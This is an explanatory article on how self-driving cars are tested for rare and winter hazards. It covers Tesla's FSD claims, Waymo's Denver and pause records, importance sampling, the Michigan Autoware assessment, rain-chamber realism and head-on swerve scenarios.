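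Tesla has made strong claims with weaker evidence. NHTSA's letter quotes a Tesla post, "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", written in reply to a video of a car doing so. The video may be genuine, but it shows only one drive. When somebody posted that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it can operate "in all conditions".

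In another post in the letter, Tesla wrote that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that the software can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". That pace is about 75 billion miles a year, but a whole fleet's mileage includes driving that people did themselves. Recording a situation such as fog also doesn't show that the software can respond to it safely.

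NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to answer, with the option of requesting an extension. In the July letter, the agency still called the problem an alleged defect and asked, for each change Tesla had made, whether it intended to recall vehicles. An engineering analysis can end without a recall, so it is too early to say that NHTSA has found the system defective. An owner's sunny commutes are not evidence against the problem seen in the nine crashes, because those drives never tested the warning.

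### Testing for winter

There is much less to say about snow, where most of the driving so far has been testing.

In September 2025, Waymo told The Denver Gazette (2025) that its newer cars had been trained for harsher weather, but that it still had to check that they had learned what they were supposed to. Walker, who was quoted in the article, said the public shouldn't expect Waymo to drive to ski resorts in a snowstorm any time soon.

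The following winter, Waymo's cars got little practice in Denver, but the company told Fish that they had met lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast. The footage Waymo released in March also showed varied conditions. Hunt noted that the car in Philadelphia was on a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while those in New York, Denver and Detroit had a harder time. Counting all of this as "driving in snow" would combine very different road conditions.

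Waymo has chosen a more demanding place to test its cars this winter. On 5 November 2026, Alaska's governor, Mike Dunleavy, announced that the company would test its Ojai and Hyundai Ioniq vehicles in heavy snow in Fairbanks. RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026) quoted the head of the local transport planning organisation, who said the cars would face conditions including ice fog, banks of ploughed snow, and road markings hidden by ice. A specialist will be at the wheel during the tests.

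Fairbanks should be an excellent place to test whether sensors keep working in extreme cold and darkness, but it may be less useful for studying the slipperiest roads. Ice near its melting point is usually slipperier than very cold ice, so a Denver street that thaws in the afternoon and refreezes after sunset could be harder to stop on than one in Alaska at −30 °C.

### Denver's record so far

Waymo opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September 2026. City officials told a council committee that the company had 60 vehicles covering about 50 square miles by mid-November. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reported that police had responded to four crashes involving Waymos since the company began driving in the city. All four caused property damage but no injuries. A police lieutenant said that Waymo was not at fault in any of them, and that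 three were hit-and-runs in which the other driver left.

This is a good record, though a short one. If all 60 cars had driven 150 miles a day for 75 days, they would have covered 675,000 miles, which is probably too high because new services tend to start with fewer cars. Over that distance, a fleet that matched Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would have about an 8% chance of no injury crashes, and a fleet with Waymo's usual rate would have about a 64% chance. On these generous assumptions, the Denver record is about eight times as likely at Waymo's usual rate as at the human benchmark.

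It provides much less evidence about snow. Even if a tenth of those miles had been on snow days, which is again generous for autumn, the fleet would have driven only 67,500 miles on them. The previous section estimated that human drivers have about 5.8 injury crashes per million miles on such days. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have about a two-thirds chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

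The cars have also made mistakes that caused no crash. One drove into a farmers' market while vendors were setting up, because a road-closure sign had been moved and the car treated it as the edge of the road. Waymos have driven into active paving work, including onto wet asphalt. These mistakes happened without snow, but they are a reason to watch how the cars behave in snow. Ploughs and parked cars can change a street's usable width from hour to hour, and the edge of a snowbank is easy to mistake for the edge of the road.

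Scott Moura, a Berkeley professor, thinks the crash studies are promising. When asked whether the cars would be safer in Denver's bad weather and roadworks, he said, "We'll see" (KUNC, *Waymo has arrived in Denver*, 2026). The KUNC reporter's own ride was uneventful.

By 4 December, Waymo had more than 100 driverless taxis in the city, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026). If 100 cars drove 150 miles each on 30 snowy days, they would cover 450,000 miles. Even if Waymo never suspended the service, that would be short of the 520,000 injury-free miles needed to show that the cars do better than human drivers in the same weather.

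Outsiders may have trouble checking the result. Colorado law prevents Denver from requiring Waymo to share its data, so the company would have to provide any count of the miles its cars drive in snow. Denver police are preparing a tool to track minor incidents that aren't crimes, such as the one at the farmers' market. The tool would help count the cars' mistakes, but not their miles. Some state lawmakers want new rules for driverless cars, and the next legislative session opens in January 2027.

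### How pauses change the record

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 23 November, citing forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides, and official safety warnings. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel. Waymo also said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews, several of which its cars had blocked five days earlier.

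Pauses are much less helpful to anyone trying to find out how the cars handle storms. The table compares human drivers with two fleets that run the same software, in an imaginary city where 2% of human driving takes place in storms.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Fleet that never pauses | Fleet that pauses in storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 3.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
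| Storms | 10 | 40 | no miles |
| All miles driven | 3.73 | 1.46 | 0.67 |

The pausing fleet is safer for its passengers, and reporting its rate as 0.67 is honest. But that rate would be the same if its cars, driven in storms, would have had 4 injury crashes per million miles instead of 40.

The comparison with human drivers is barely distorted in this example, because leaving storms out of the human figures too would lower them only from 3.73 to 3.6. The problem is in the storm row, which someone deciding whether to travel in a blizzard would want to read.

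A partial pause can be more misleading than a complete one. A company that runs its cars in light snow but withdraws them when it gets heavy will build up a record of "driving in snow" that includes none of the worst snow. In November, Waymo promised San Francisco riders that it would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". A similar rule in Denver would also exclude some of the hours after a storm, when the sky is clear but the streets are still icy.

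Companies can't avoid every danger by pausing service, though. The cars that got stuck on 18 November were on the road despite hours of monitoring, and there can be less warning of ice on a bridge than of a storm. A fleet that nearly always avoids bad weather will still have some cars caught in it, and their software will have driven very little in those conditions.

Waymo could keep collecting evidence during a pause by sending cars out without passengers and with specialists at the wheel. It did this on freeways in November, when it suspended commercial rides but continued testing with specialists, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Supervised miles are normally weak evidence about driverless operation, but they could be somewhat better evidence on ice, because a specialist who takes over a sliding car can't give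 it more grip. The specialist could still slow the car before it reached the ice, so Waymo would have to record those interventions too.

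## How can rare conditions be tested without waiting for them?

Test cars sent to Fairbanks drive on ice more often, but most of their miles there will still be uneventful. A car can drive on frozen roads all winter without another vehicle sliding into its path. In ordinary weather, Waymo's cars had only nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment in 271.3 million miles, or about one every 30 million miles. Engineers therefore have to create such an emergency to learn how a car handles it on ice.

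### Why ordinary miles teach so little

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that dangerous events are so rare, and can happen in so many ways, that most driving data contain very little information about them.

Suppose a certain emergency arises once every million miles, and that one car crashes in 2% of these emergencies and another in 20%. After a million miles, each car will have faced the emergency about once, and most likely neither will have crashed. In 100 staged emergencies, the better car would crash about twice and the worse one about 20 times. To face 100 of them in ordinary traffic, each car would have to drive about 100 million miles.

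Rarity also makes the software harder to train. Engineers train a neural network by averaging over a batch of examples to estimate which adjustment would improve it. If only one example in a million is informative, the others contribute mostly noise. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the estimated adjustment is at least a million times what it would be with only the informative examples. The problem gets worse as the software becomes safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from.

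Picking out the informative examples isn't easy either. Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version of the argument, warned that crashes alone may not be enough, because the software also needs examples of near misses.

### Tracks and weather chambers

On a closed track, engineers can choose the car's speed, where an obstacle is and when it moves, and then repeat the test. Proving grounds use frozen lakes, or smooth tiles kept wet by sprinklers, to reproduce low grip. Engineers measure the surface's friction coefficient, send the car onto it at a set speed, and record when the wheels slip, the stopping distance and whether the car stays in its lane. Waymo says it uses closed courses to teach its cars to recognise and respond to losing traction on ice.

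Wet tiles give nearly the same grip in July as in January, but they don't look like an icy road. A car could brake well on them and still fail to recognise black ice, because the tiles test only how the car responds once it has lost grip. A frozen lake looks more realistic, though its grip changes as the sun warms it and repeated braking polishes it. Both are also much emptier than a city street. Each run takes time to set up, so a track is better for a modest number of careful tests than for thousands of variations.

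A weather chamber surrounds a real car and its sensors with artificial rain, fog or snow. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several such facilities, including Jtown in Japan, which produces rain at 30, 50 and 80 mm per hour, and CARISSMA in Germany, which can reach about 104 mm per hour. Waymo has published a picture of one of its cars in a snow chamber.

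Engineers can use a weather chamber to find out how much rain stops a lidar from detecting a dummy pedestrian, because they can increase the rain while keeping everything else the same. But most chambers are too short for a car to drive at normal speed, so the tests leave out the spray from lorries and the ice that builds up over an hour on the road. The floor may also have much better grip than a street in the same weather.

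### Recorded drives and reconstructed crashes

A company can also run new software on sensor recordings from an old drive in snow. The recordings include the false points that real snow caused in the lidar data, so engineers can check whether the new version detects a pedestrian that the old one missed.

Replaying a recording is a good way to test what a car detects, but a poor way to test what happens when the car then acts differently, because the recording doesn't change in response to the software. If the new version brakes two seconds earlier than the old one did, the images still show the view from the old car's position, and the driver behind carries on as before. The recording also can't show whether braking earlier would have made the wheels slip.

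When a crash is reconstructed in a simulator, the tested car can drive differently from the car in the original crash. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) starts with 143 video-recorded crashes in China, each between two passenger cars. Zhou estimated a car's speed by counting the video frames it took to pass between two reference points. If the points are 12 metres apart and the car takes 24 frames at 30 frames per second, it took 0.8 seconds and was travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h.

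Zhou studied rear-end crashes in which the car behind was controlled by Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Varying the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and how hard the front car braked gave 60,480 scenarios. A search program designed to find the dangerous scenarios without running them all found 97% of those in which Apollo crashed.

None of the 60,480 scenarios included ice. Only two of the 143 crashes happened on frozen roads, and Zhou built the test from the most common conditions, a straight, dry road on a clear day. This is a sensible place to start, but choosing scenarios by how common they are will almost inevitably leave out ice. The scenarios also left out hard braking by the car in front. After Zhou removed outliers, that car braked at no more than 1.85 m/s² on average, about a quarter of what tyres can manage on dry asphalt.

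In these simulations, the front car follows a preset path whatever Apollo does. That matters little when Apollo is following the car, but it would matter a lot with an oncoming driver who might swerve in response. The crashes also come from human drivers, and self-driving software may crash in situations that people find easy.

### Simulation and generated worlds

In a full simulation, software generates the road, the traffic and sometimes the sensor readings. Engineers can run many copies at once, change one detail at a time and let the simulated car crash any number of times. Waymo says simulation lets it keep learning about winter long after the snow has melted, and prepare for events such as the New Orleans snowfall of early 2025, which it described as a once-in-100-years event.

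A simulation's results are only as reliable as its models of tyres, sensors and other people. If the simulated snow has too much grip, the car will pass tests it would fail on the road. If the simulated drivers give way too readily, the car will rarely need to take evasive action.

Some developers now use world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings to generate what happens next in a scene. They can produce new streets and traffic without an engineer designing every object. They may eventually make simulated drivers and sensor readings more realistic, but a University of Michigan group that tests self-driving software thinks they need much more research before testers can rely on them. Winter tests also need realistic braking, and a world model that learned mostly from dry roads could generate a convincing snowy street on which cars stop as quickly as they would on bare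 asphalt.

### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

A simulator that faithfully reproduces ordinary traffic also reproduces its long uneventful stretches, so simulation alone does not remove the curse of rarity. Engineers can make dangerous events more frequent, but the raw crash rate will then be far too high. Importance sampling can correct this.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a drive *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The engineers run *n* test drives and weight each crash by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

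estimated chance of a crash = (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the car crashes on drive *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Drive *x* comes up in testing with probability *q*(*x*), and each crash on it counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) crashes. On average, the drive therefore contributes *p*(*x*)*I*(*x*), the same as in ordinary traffic.

Take an emergency that naturally happens on one trip in a million, and a test in which it happens on one trip in 100. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001. In 10,000 simulated trips, the car meets the emergency about 100 times. If it crashes in 20 of them, the estimate is:

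20 × 0.0001 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0000002, or one crash in 5 million trips

An emergency that occurs on one in a million trips, and in which the car crashes 20% of the time, should produce one crash per five million trips. Without importance sampling, a simulation would need about 100 million trips to include that emergency 100 times.

The calculation depends on the emergency happening on one trip in a million. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the weight should be 0.001, and the estimated risk from this emergency is ten times too low. The table shows the effect on the total if all other crashes add up to one per million trips.

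| Natural frequency of the emergency | Weight | Crashes per million trips from the emergency | Total crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million trips | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 in a million trips | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 0.001 | 2 | 3 |

If a simulation uses the wrong weight for how often a scenario occurs, running it more times doesn't help, because every run repeats the error. This is a serious problem for winter driving because nobody has a good count of how often a car rounds a bend onto black ice and meets another vehicle sliding towards it.

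The test is still useful without that count. The 20% crash rate doesn't depend on how often the emergency happens, so engineers can use it to compare two versions of the software, or the car with a human driver. If an alert person would crash in 40% of the same emergencies, the car's risk from them is half the human's, as long as both face them equally often. A car that slows down before icy bends might face fewer of them, and the comparison wouldn't measure that difference.

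Importance sampling also becomes unreliable when the test changes many things at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, calculate the weight of a whole drive by multiplying the ratios from every moment in it:

weight of the drive = [*p*(move 1)/*q*(move 1)] × [*p*(move 2)/*q*(move 2)] × …

Suppose a test alters 50 independent details, and each multiplies a drive's weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average weight is 1, as it should be. But a typical drive gets 25 of each factor, for a weight of 0.75²⁵, or about 0.0008. A few drives with very large weights then dominate the estimate, which can jump whenever another one appears. Liu and Feng say this is why many earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few other vehicles.

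### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues found a way to use importance sampling in busier traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, to train the vehicles around the tested car to behave normally most of the time and do something dangerous at well-chosen moments. Because the test changes so few moves, most of the ratios in the product are 1.

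Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because there were too few dangerous moments to learn from. The researchers' "dense" version discarded every moment when a crash was not realistically possible and joined the remaining moments together. In a simpler task, where the software only had to make the tested car crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The dense version learned to cause more crashes, while ordinary training on all the data made no progress.

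They then estimated a simulated car's crash rate over 400 metres of two-lane highway. Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic but an average of about 91,000 in the trained traffic, around 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 0.3% of tests in the trained traffic and in about one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. To correct for this difference, they counted each crash in the trained traffic as, on average, about 1/20,000 of a crash.

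Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result from their ordinary simulated traffic. It is unbiased for real roads only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Feng said the method could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems, where dangerous events are also rare (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

### The Michigan assessment

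Researchers at the University of Michigan have since built these ideas into a full safety assessment. Henry Liu, who led it, also co-wrote the 2023 study and both papers on the curse of rarity, so this line of work comes largely from one group. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the assessment mainly on Autoware, an open-source driving system. They want independent bodies to run such black-box tests on commercial cars because companies publish few details of their own testing.

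The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving exam and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For that skill, the researchers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a driving dataset to see which speeds and gaps occur in traffic. They sorted the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake, then excluded those that needed almost no braking and those in which no driver could avoid a collision. They drew test cases from the rest, taking more from the difficult ones.

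In simulation, Autoware attempted each case three times. A single collision was enough to fail the skill.

| Skill | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
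| Traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% | Fail |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 7% | Fail |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% | Fail |
| Vehicle joining a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

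Autoware passed 6 of the 14, often by being very cautious. When a vehicle cut in, it overreacted 81% of the time, which avoids hitting that vehicle but could cause a driver behind to hit Autoware.

A pass is supposed to give 95% confidence that the car has the skill. That figure depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. The harder the case, the narrower the range of cases treated as similar. The assumption is reasonable on dry roads, but it would need checking on ice, where a small drop in grip can turn a comfortable stop into a slide.

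#### The Driving Intelligence Test

The second part measures a crash rate in continuous traffic. The researchers built a digital copy of Mcity, the university's test track, with an urban main road, six junctions with traffic lights, and three roundabouts. To make the simulated drivers as dangerous as real ones, they gave each a small chance of ignoring a nearby vehicle for a while, and adjusted these chances until the types of crash matched local records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data.

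They then made dangerous moves more frequent, ran Autoware on the route about 3,500 times, and used importance sampling to correct for the extra danger. Autoware had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The comparison isn't exact, because a simulator records every contact, including those below 5 mph that people often don't report. But unreported contacts can't plausibly explain a thousandfold difference.

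Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because researchers can get access to it, and they say it may not perform as well as commercial systems. Applying the number to Waymo or Tesla would therefore be a mistake.

The test also found faults that the researchers were not looking for. At one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its route around a vehicle that was edging in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a test with a few fixed positions could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the problem and Autoware's developers fixed it. Autoware also stopped in a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

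#### On the track

The researchers also tested two real cars at Mcity. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving faced a dummy car turning left in front of it and a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. The dummies moved on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damage. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each kind. This is encouraging, but a car that failed one case in ten would still have about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row.

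For the traffic test, a Lincoln running Autoware drove on the empty track while a computer surrounded it with virtual vehicles. It crashed into several of them, as it had in simulation. In one case, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it.

None of the Michigan tests covered bad weather. The researchers restricted them to daytime, sunny or cloudy skies, and roads with a 30 mph limit. Simulated fog would not have affected Autoware, because the researchers bypassed its cameras and lidar and gave the software the exact location of everything.

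The method could in principle cover winter driving. The researchers would need to simulate a driver who sees the danger but can't stop, which is a different failure from ignoring a nearby vehicle. They would also need human crash rates on snowy roads to calibrate the simulation. If the Michigan crash records include winter crashes, the current simulated drivers already crash on a sunny day as often as real drivers do across the whole year.

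Liu and colleagues also warn against testing only extreme cases. They cite research in which more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test routine driving too, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe. If cars drove 99% of their miles in good conditions and had 90% of their crashes there, they would be about eleven times as likely to crash per mile in bad conditions.

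### Does artificial rain behave like rain?

Rain is the best-studied example of how to check simulated weather. Test facilities usually describe it by its intensity in millimetres per hour, but Xia and colleagues report that the machine's setting can be a poor guide to the actual intensity. ROADVIEW, a European project, found that settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour at the CARISSMA facility produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. At PAVIN, a French fog and rain chamber, a setting of 175 mm per hour produced about 139.

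Artificial rain can match the intensity of real rain but have different drops. In real rain, bigger drops generally fall faster. A sprinkler can produce the same intensity with many small, slow drops, which scatter a lidar's pulses differently. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, a target returned fewer lidar points as the artificial rain got heavier, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting. The researchers who ran the experiment attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles and the drops they produced, but someone who looked only at the intensity might have concluded that lidar works better in very heavy rain.

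Xia and colleagues measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, all under one setting labelled "drizzle". At each point, an instrument sorted the drops by size and speed. They compared the pattern with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain from the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, and gave each point a realism score, *w*. For each path that a car's sensors might look along, they then calculated an equivalent rainfall:

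equivalent rainfall = (*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

*R*₁ is the measured intensity at the first point, and so on. If a path has three points with 5, 10 and 15 mm of rain per hour and realism scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, its average rainfall is 10 mm per hour, but its equivalent rainfall is about 8.6, because the heaviest rain was the least realistic.

Rainfall varied widely between the paths. Two paths less than a metre apart averaged 11.3 and 6.4 mm per hour, so parking the test car slightly to one side could nearly halve the rain in front of its sensors, even with the rain controls unchanged.

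The researchers also placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared its readings with those from the same setup in real rain. The path with the most realistic drops, which scored 0.69 out of 1, failed this check because the lidar recorded too many points on the dummy. They preferred two other paths that gave more natural lidar readings and steadier rain, although their drops scored only 0.43 and 0.46.

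This is a much better check than reading the dial, but it doesn't prove that a car that copes on the preferred paths will cope in real rain. The lidar readings helped to choose the paths, so they can't independently confirm the choice, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. The samples of real rain stop at 20 mm per hour, well short of Jtown's lowest setting. The study also covered only one setting at one facility and didn't examine grip.

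### What the same check would need for snow

Snow tests need a similar check for the snow in the air and another for the road. For the first, researchers would compare the size, speed, wetness and number of artificial flakes with those of real ones, then see whether the sensors respond the same way to both. In the Michigan lidar data described earlier, snow that had settled on cars mattered more than snow in the air, so a test would also need snow-covered vehicles and people in winter clothes.

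A single friction coefficient for the road would be as crude as a single rainfall setting, because a car's left wheels may be on ice while its right wheels are on wet asphalt. Researchers would have to measure grip along the path of each wheel, using the tyres that the company fits and at the temperatures in which it plans to operate. They should also record how the force changes as a tyre begins to slip, because that determines whether the car can recover from a small skid.

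A small error in a simulator's friction value matters a great deal on ice, as does an error in a car's own estimate of grip. If the simulator gives an icy road a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.15 instead of the real 0.10, a simulated car braking from 50 km/h can stop just short of a stalled lorry that a real car, braking from the same point, would hit at about 29 km/h.

A simulated road also has to look like a real road with the same grip. If a simulator draws black ice as ordinary wet asphalt but gives it a very low friction coefficient, it tests whether the car can cope with a surprise. If it draws the ice with an obvious shine, the car gets a warning that a real road may not give. Engineers can run both versions, but they shouldn't report success on the shiny ice as evidence that the car can cope with ice that looks like wet asphalt.

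As a final check, engineers would test the simulator against an icy track that wasn't used to build it. They would record its predictions of stopping distances, skids and missed detections, then run the same tests with a real car. If the predictions matched the results across several surfaces and speeds, we would have good reason to trust the simulator on similar roads. A simulator that predicts the average stopping distance correctly but misses the occasional long slide could still be badly wrong about crashes.

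### Can a simulator test what nobody imagined?

Simulation is the only safe way to put a car through thousands of head-on emergencies, and developers can rerun the whole set whenever the software changes. Waymo says it combines simulation with tests on closed courses and real roads, where engineers can discover that the simulator was wrong. But its account doesn't include any test results, so outsiders can't judge how well the simulated snow matches real snow.

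A simulator can reveal faults that its builders never imagined, although critics object that it tests only what they did imagine. Nobody had designed a test for the roundabout fault in Autoware, for example. It emerged because ordinary vehicles met in an unplanned combination of positions. A large simulation can find many such failures, probably more than a team of engineers could think of.

But the objection holds for anything the simulator doesn't contain. In San Antonio, Waymo's car detected the floodwater and drove on at reduced speed. A simulator could reproduce that mistake only if it included water too deep to cross. If every simulated puddle were shallow, slowing down would look correct however many times the test ran.

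Importance sampling can't account for events missing from the simulator. It can turn a one-in-a-million event into a one-in-a-hundred event, but if the builders left an event out, its probability *p*(*x*) is zero and it adds nothing to the estimated risk. The estimate would look just as precise, because its error margin covers only the randomness of events the simulator includes.

Road driving and viral videos help the people who build simulators decide which hazards to add. A single incident is reason enough, such as a Waymo in a flooded street or a car that mistakes a snowbank for the edge of the road. Engineers can then simulate the hazard thousands of times, varying the depth of the water or snow, the light and the traffic, which no fleet could do by waiting for another storm.

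## How should a car's response to an oncoming vehicle that swerves into its lane be tested?

On a two-lane road, cars going in opposite directions often pass within two metres of each other. If one swerves across the centre line, the other may have little more than a second to respond. Waymo's cars have had too few head-on crashes to show how well they respond, so engineers have to stage such swerves to test the cars.

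### What testers can vary

The time available depends on the speed of both cars and the gap between them when the oncoming car crosses the line:

time available = gap ÷ (test car's speed + oncoming car's speed)

The oncoming car's angle also matters. At 80 km/h and an angle of 2°, it moves sideways at about 0.8 m/s, so after 1.35 seconds it is only a metre into the lane. At 10°, the sideways speed is 3.9 m/s, and the car crosses the whole lane in that time. Steering towards the shoulder should work well against the slow drift, but against the sharp swerve it could put the test car in the oncoming car's path.

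Testers also need to vary what is beside the road, which might be a paved shoulder, a ditch or a bank of ploughed snow. They should measure grip on the shoulder as well as in the lane, since a plough may have cleared only the lane.

Testers also have to decide when to start timing the response. In the simulated test that Autoware failed at the University of Michigan, Liu and colleagues started timing as soon as the oncoming car began to move sideways. Their lanes were 3.8 metres wide and their cars 2 metres wide, so the side of a car in the middle of its lane was 0.9 metres from the line. At 80 km/h and an angle of 5°, the car would take nearly half a second to reach the line. Software that immediately recognises the sideways movement gains that time to respond.

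### A worked example

Suppose both cars are travelling at 80 km/h and are 60 metres apart when one crosses the line. They approach each other at 44.4 m/s, which leaves 1.35 seconds. Suppose also that the test car has to move 2 metres sideways to get clear. Its sideways acceleration can't exceed µ*g*, so the shortest time in which it can do this is:

*t* = √(2 × 2 m ÷ µ*g*)

The last two columns of the table show what a car could achieve if it reacted after half a second and then either steered or braked as hard as the surface allowed.

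| Surface | µ | Shortest time to move 2 m | Time left to react | Sideways movement if it steers | Speed lost if it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 0.71 s | 0.64 s | 2.8 m | 26 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 1.28 s | 0.07 s | 0.9 m | 8 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 2.02 s | none | 0.35 m | 3 km/h |

On dry asphalt, a car that reacts quickly can escape. On packed snow, it would have to react almost instantly. On ice, even a car that reacted instantly would be two-thirds of a second too late, so faster software wouldn't help.

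Slowing down before the swerve helps much more than braking after it. If the test car were already down to 50 km/h on the ice, it would have 1.66 seconds, which still isn't enough to get clear. But the cars would approach each other at 130 km/h instead of 160, a reduction about ten times what the car could achieve by braking after the swerve. When two cars of equal mass collide head-on and lock together, the velocity of each changes by half their closing speed, so the change would be 65 km/h instead of 80.

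The calculation leaves out factors that would make escape harder. Tyres take a moment to build up sideways force, and a car that has just moved 2 metres at the limit of grip is still moving sideways. On dry asphalt, its sideways speed would be 5.6 m/s, and it would need another 2 metres to straighten out. If the car had to be travelling straight again within the first 2 metres, the manoeuvre would take at least 1.0 second on dry asphalt and 2.9 seconds on ice.

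Other simplifications may make escape look harder than it is. The oncoming car may enter the lane only partway, and its driver may brake or steer back. The test car might then need to move less than 2 metres, or have more time to move. Testers therefore need to run many versions of the emergency.

### Why counting crashes is not enough

If the collision is unavoidable, every car fails a test that counts only crashes. Impact speed is a better measure because it distinguishes a car that slowed down well beforehand from one that hit at 80 km/h.

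Counting crashes can also favour the wrong manoeuvre. Suppose that in an emergency on ice, a frontal collision has a 30% chance of seriously injuring someone. If the test car spins and the oncoming car hits its side, the chance is 60%, because a door protects people less than the front of a car does.

| | Brake and stay in the lane | Steer for the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0% | 20% |
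| Frontal collision | 100% | 30% |
| Side collision after a spin | 0% | 50% |
| Chance of a serious injury | 30% | 39% |

Steering prevents one crash in five but causes more serious injuries.

Waymo scores both collisions and injuries in its own tests. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) calculated the probability of a serious injury from the physics of each simulated collision. They counted a collision between vehicles as a serious-injury event if that probability was at least 5%. The threshold was 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

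A threshold is useful for adding up results, but it hides differences between very severe crashes. Head-on collisions at closing speeds of 160 and 130 km/h would almost certainly both exceed the 5% threshold, so a car that slowed from 80 to 50 km/h would get no credit. For this test, testers should report the probability itself.

Kusano and colleagues' collision count excludes impacts that happen while Waymo's car is stationary. This makes it easier to identify collisions that the car's own behaviour contributed to. But passengers in a stopped car can still suffer serious injuries when an oncoming car hits it, which is a good reason to score injuries separately.

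Waymo's method also leaves out secondary collisions, such as when its car swerves into the next lane and a vehicle there hits it. Kusano and colleagues say that including these would require estimating how other drivers behave. That is difficult, but leaving them out favours swerving, especially on ice, where the drivers behind may be unable to stop. A test on ice should continue until every vehicle has stopped or is safely under control.

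Testers should also record any loss of control, even if there is no collision. A car that spins across the road without hitting anything might hit a tree on the next run.

### Braking, the shoulder or the other lane

Braking makes the crash less severe and keeps the car facing forward, the direction in which its structure and airbags protect passengers best. It also makes the car's path easier for the oncoming driver to predict. But it leaves the car in the way and barely slows it on ice.

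Steering toward the shoulder takes the car away from other oncoming traffic. It is usually the better direction if the oncoming driver has drifted over the line, because a driver who notices the mistake will probably steer back into their own lane. However, a cyclist may be on the shoulder, or it may have less grip than the lane.

Steering into the oncoming lane can work if the oncoming car is crossing sharply and has left that lane empty. But it is the most dangerous choice if the other driver corrects, because both cars then end up in the same lane again. More traffic may also be following the oncoming car.

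A car can brake and swerve at the same time, but braking uses grip that the swerve needs. A good test would let the software choose a manoeuvre, then compare the result with those of the other options. Testers should also judge the choice by the information available to the car at the time, because nobody can be sure that an oncoming driver will steer back.

### A reference driver who is always watching

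Waymo compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a simulated driver that is sober and looking at the danger when it begins. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human driver always meets this standard, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

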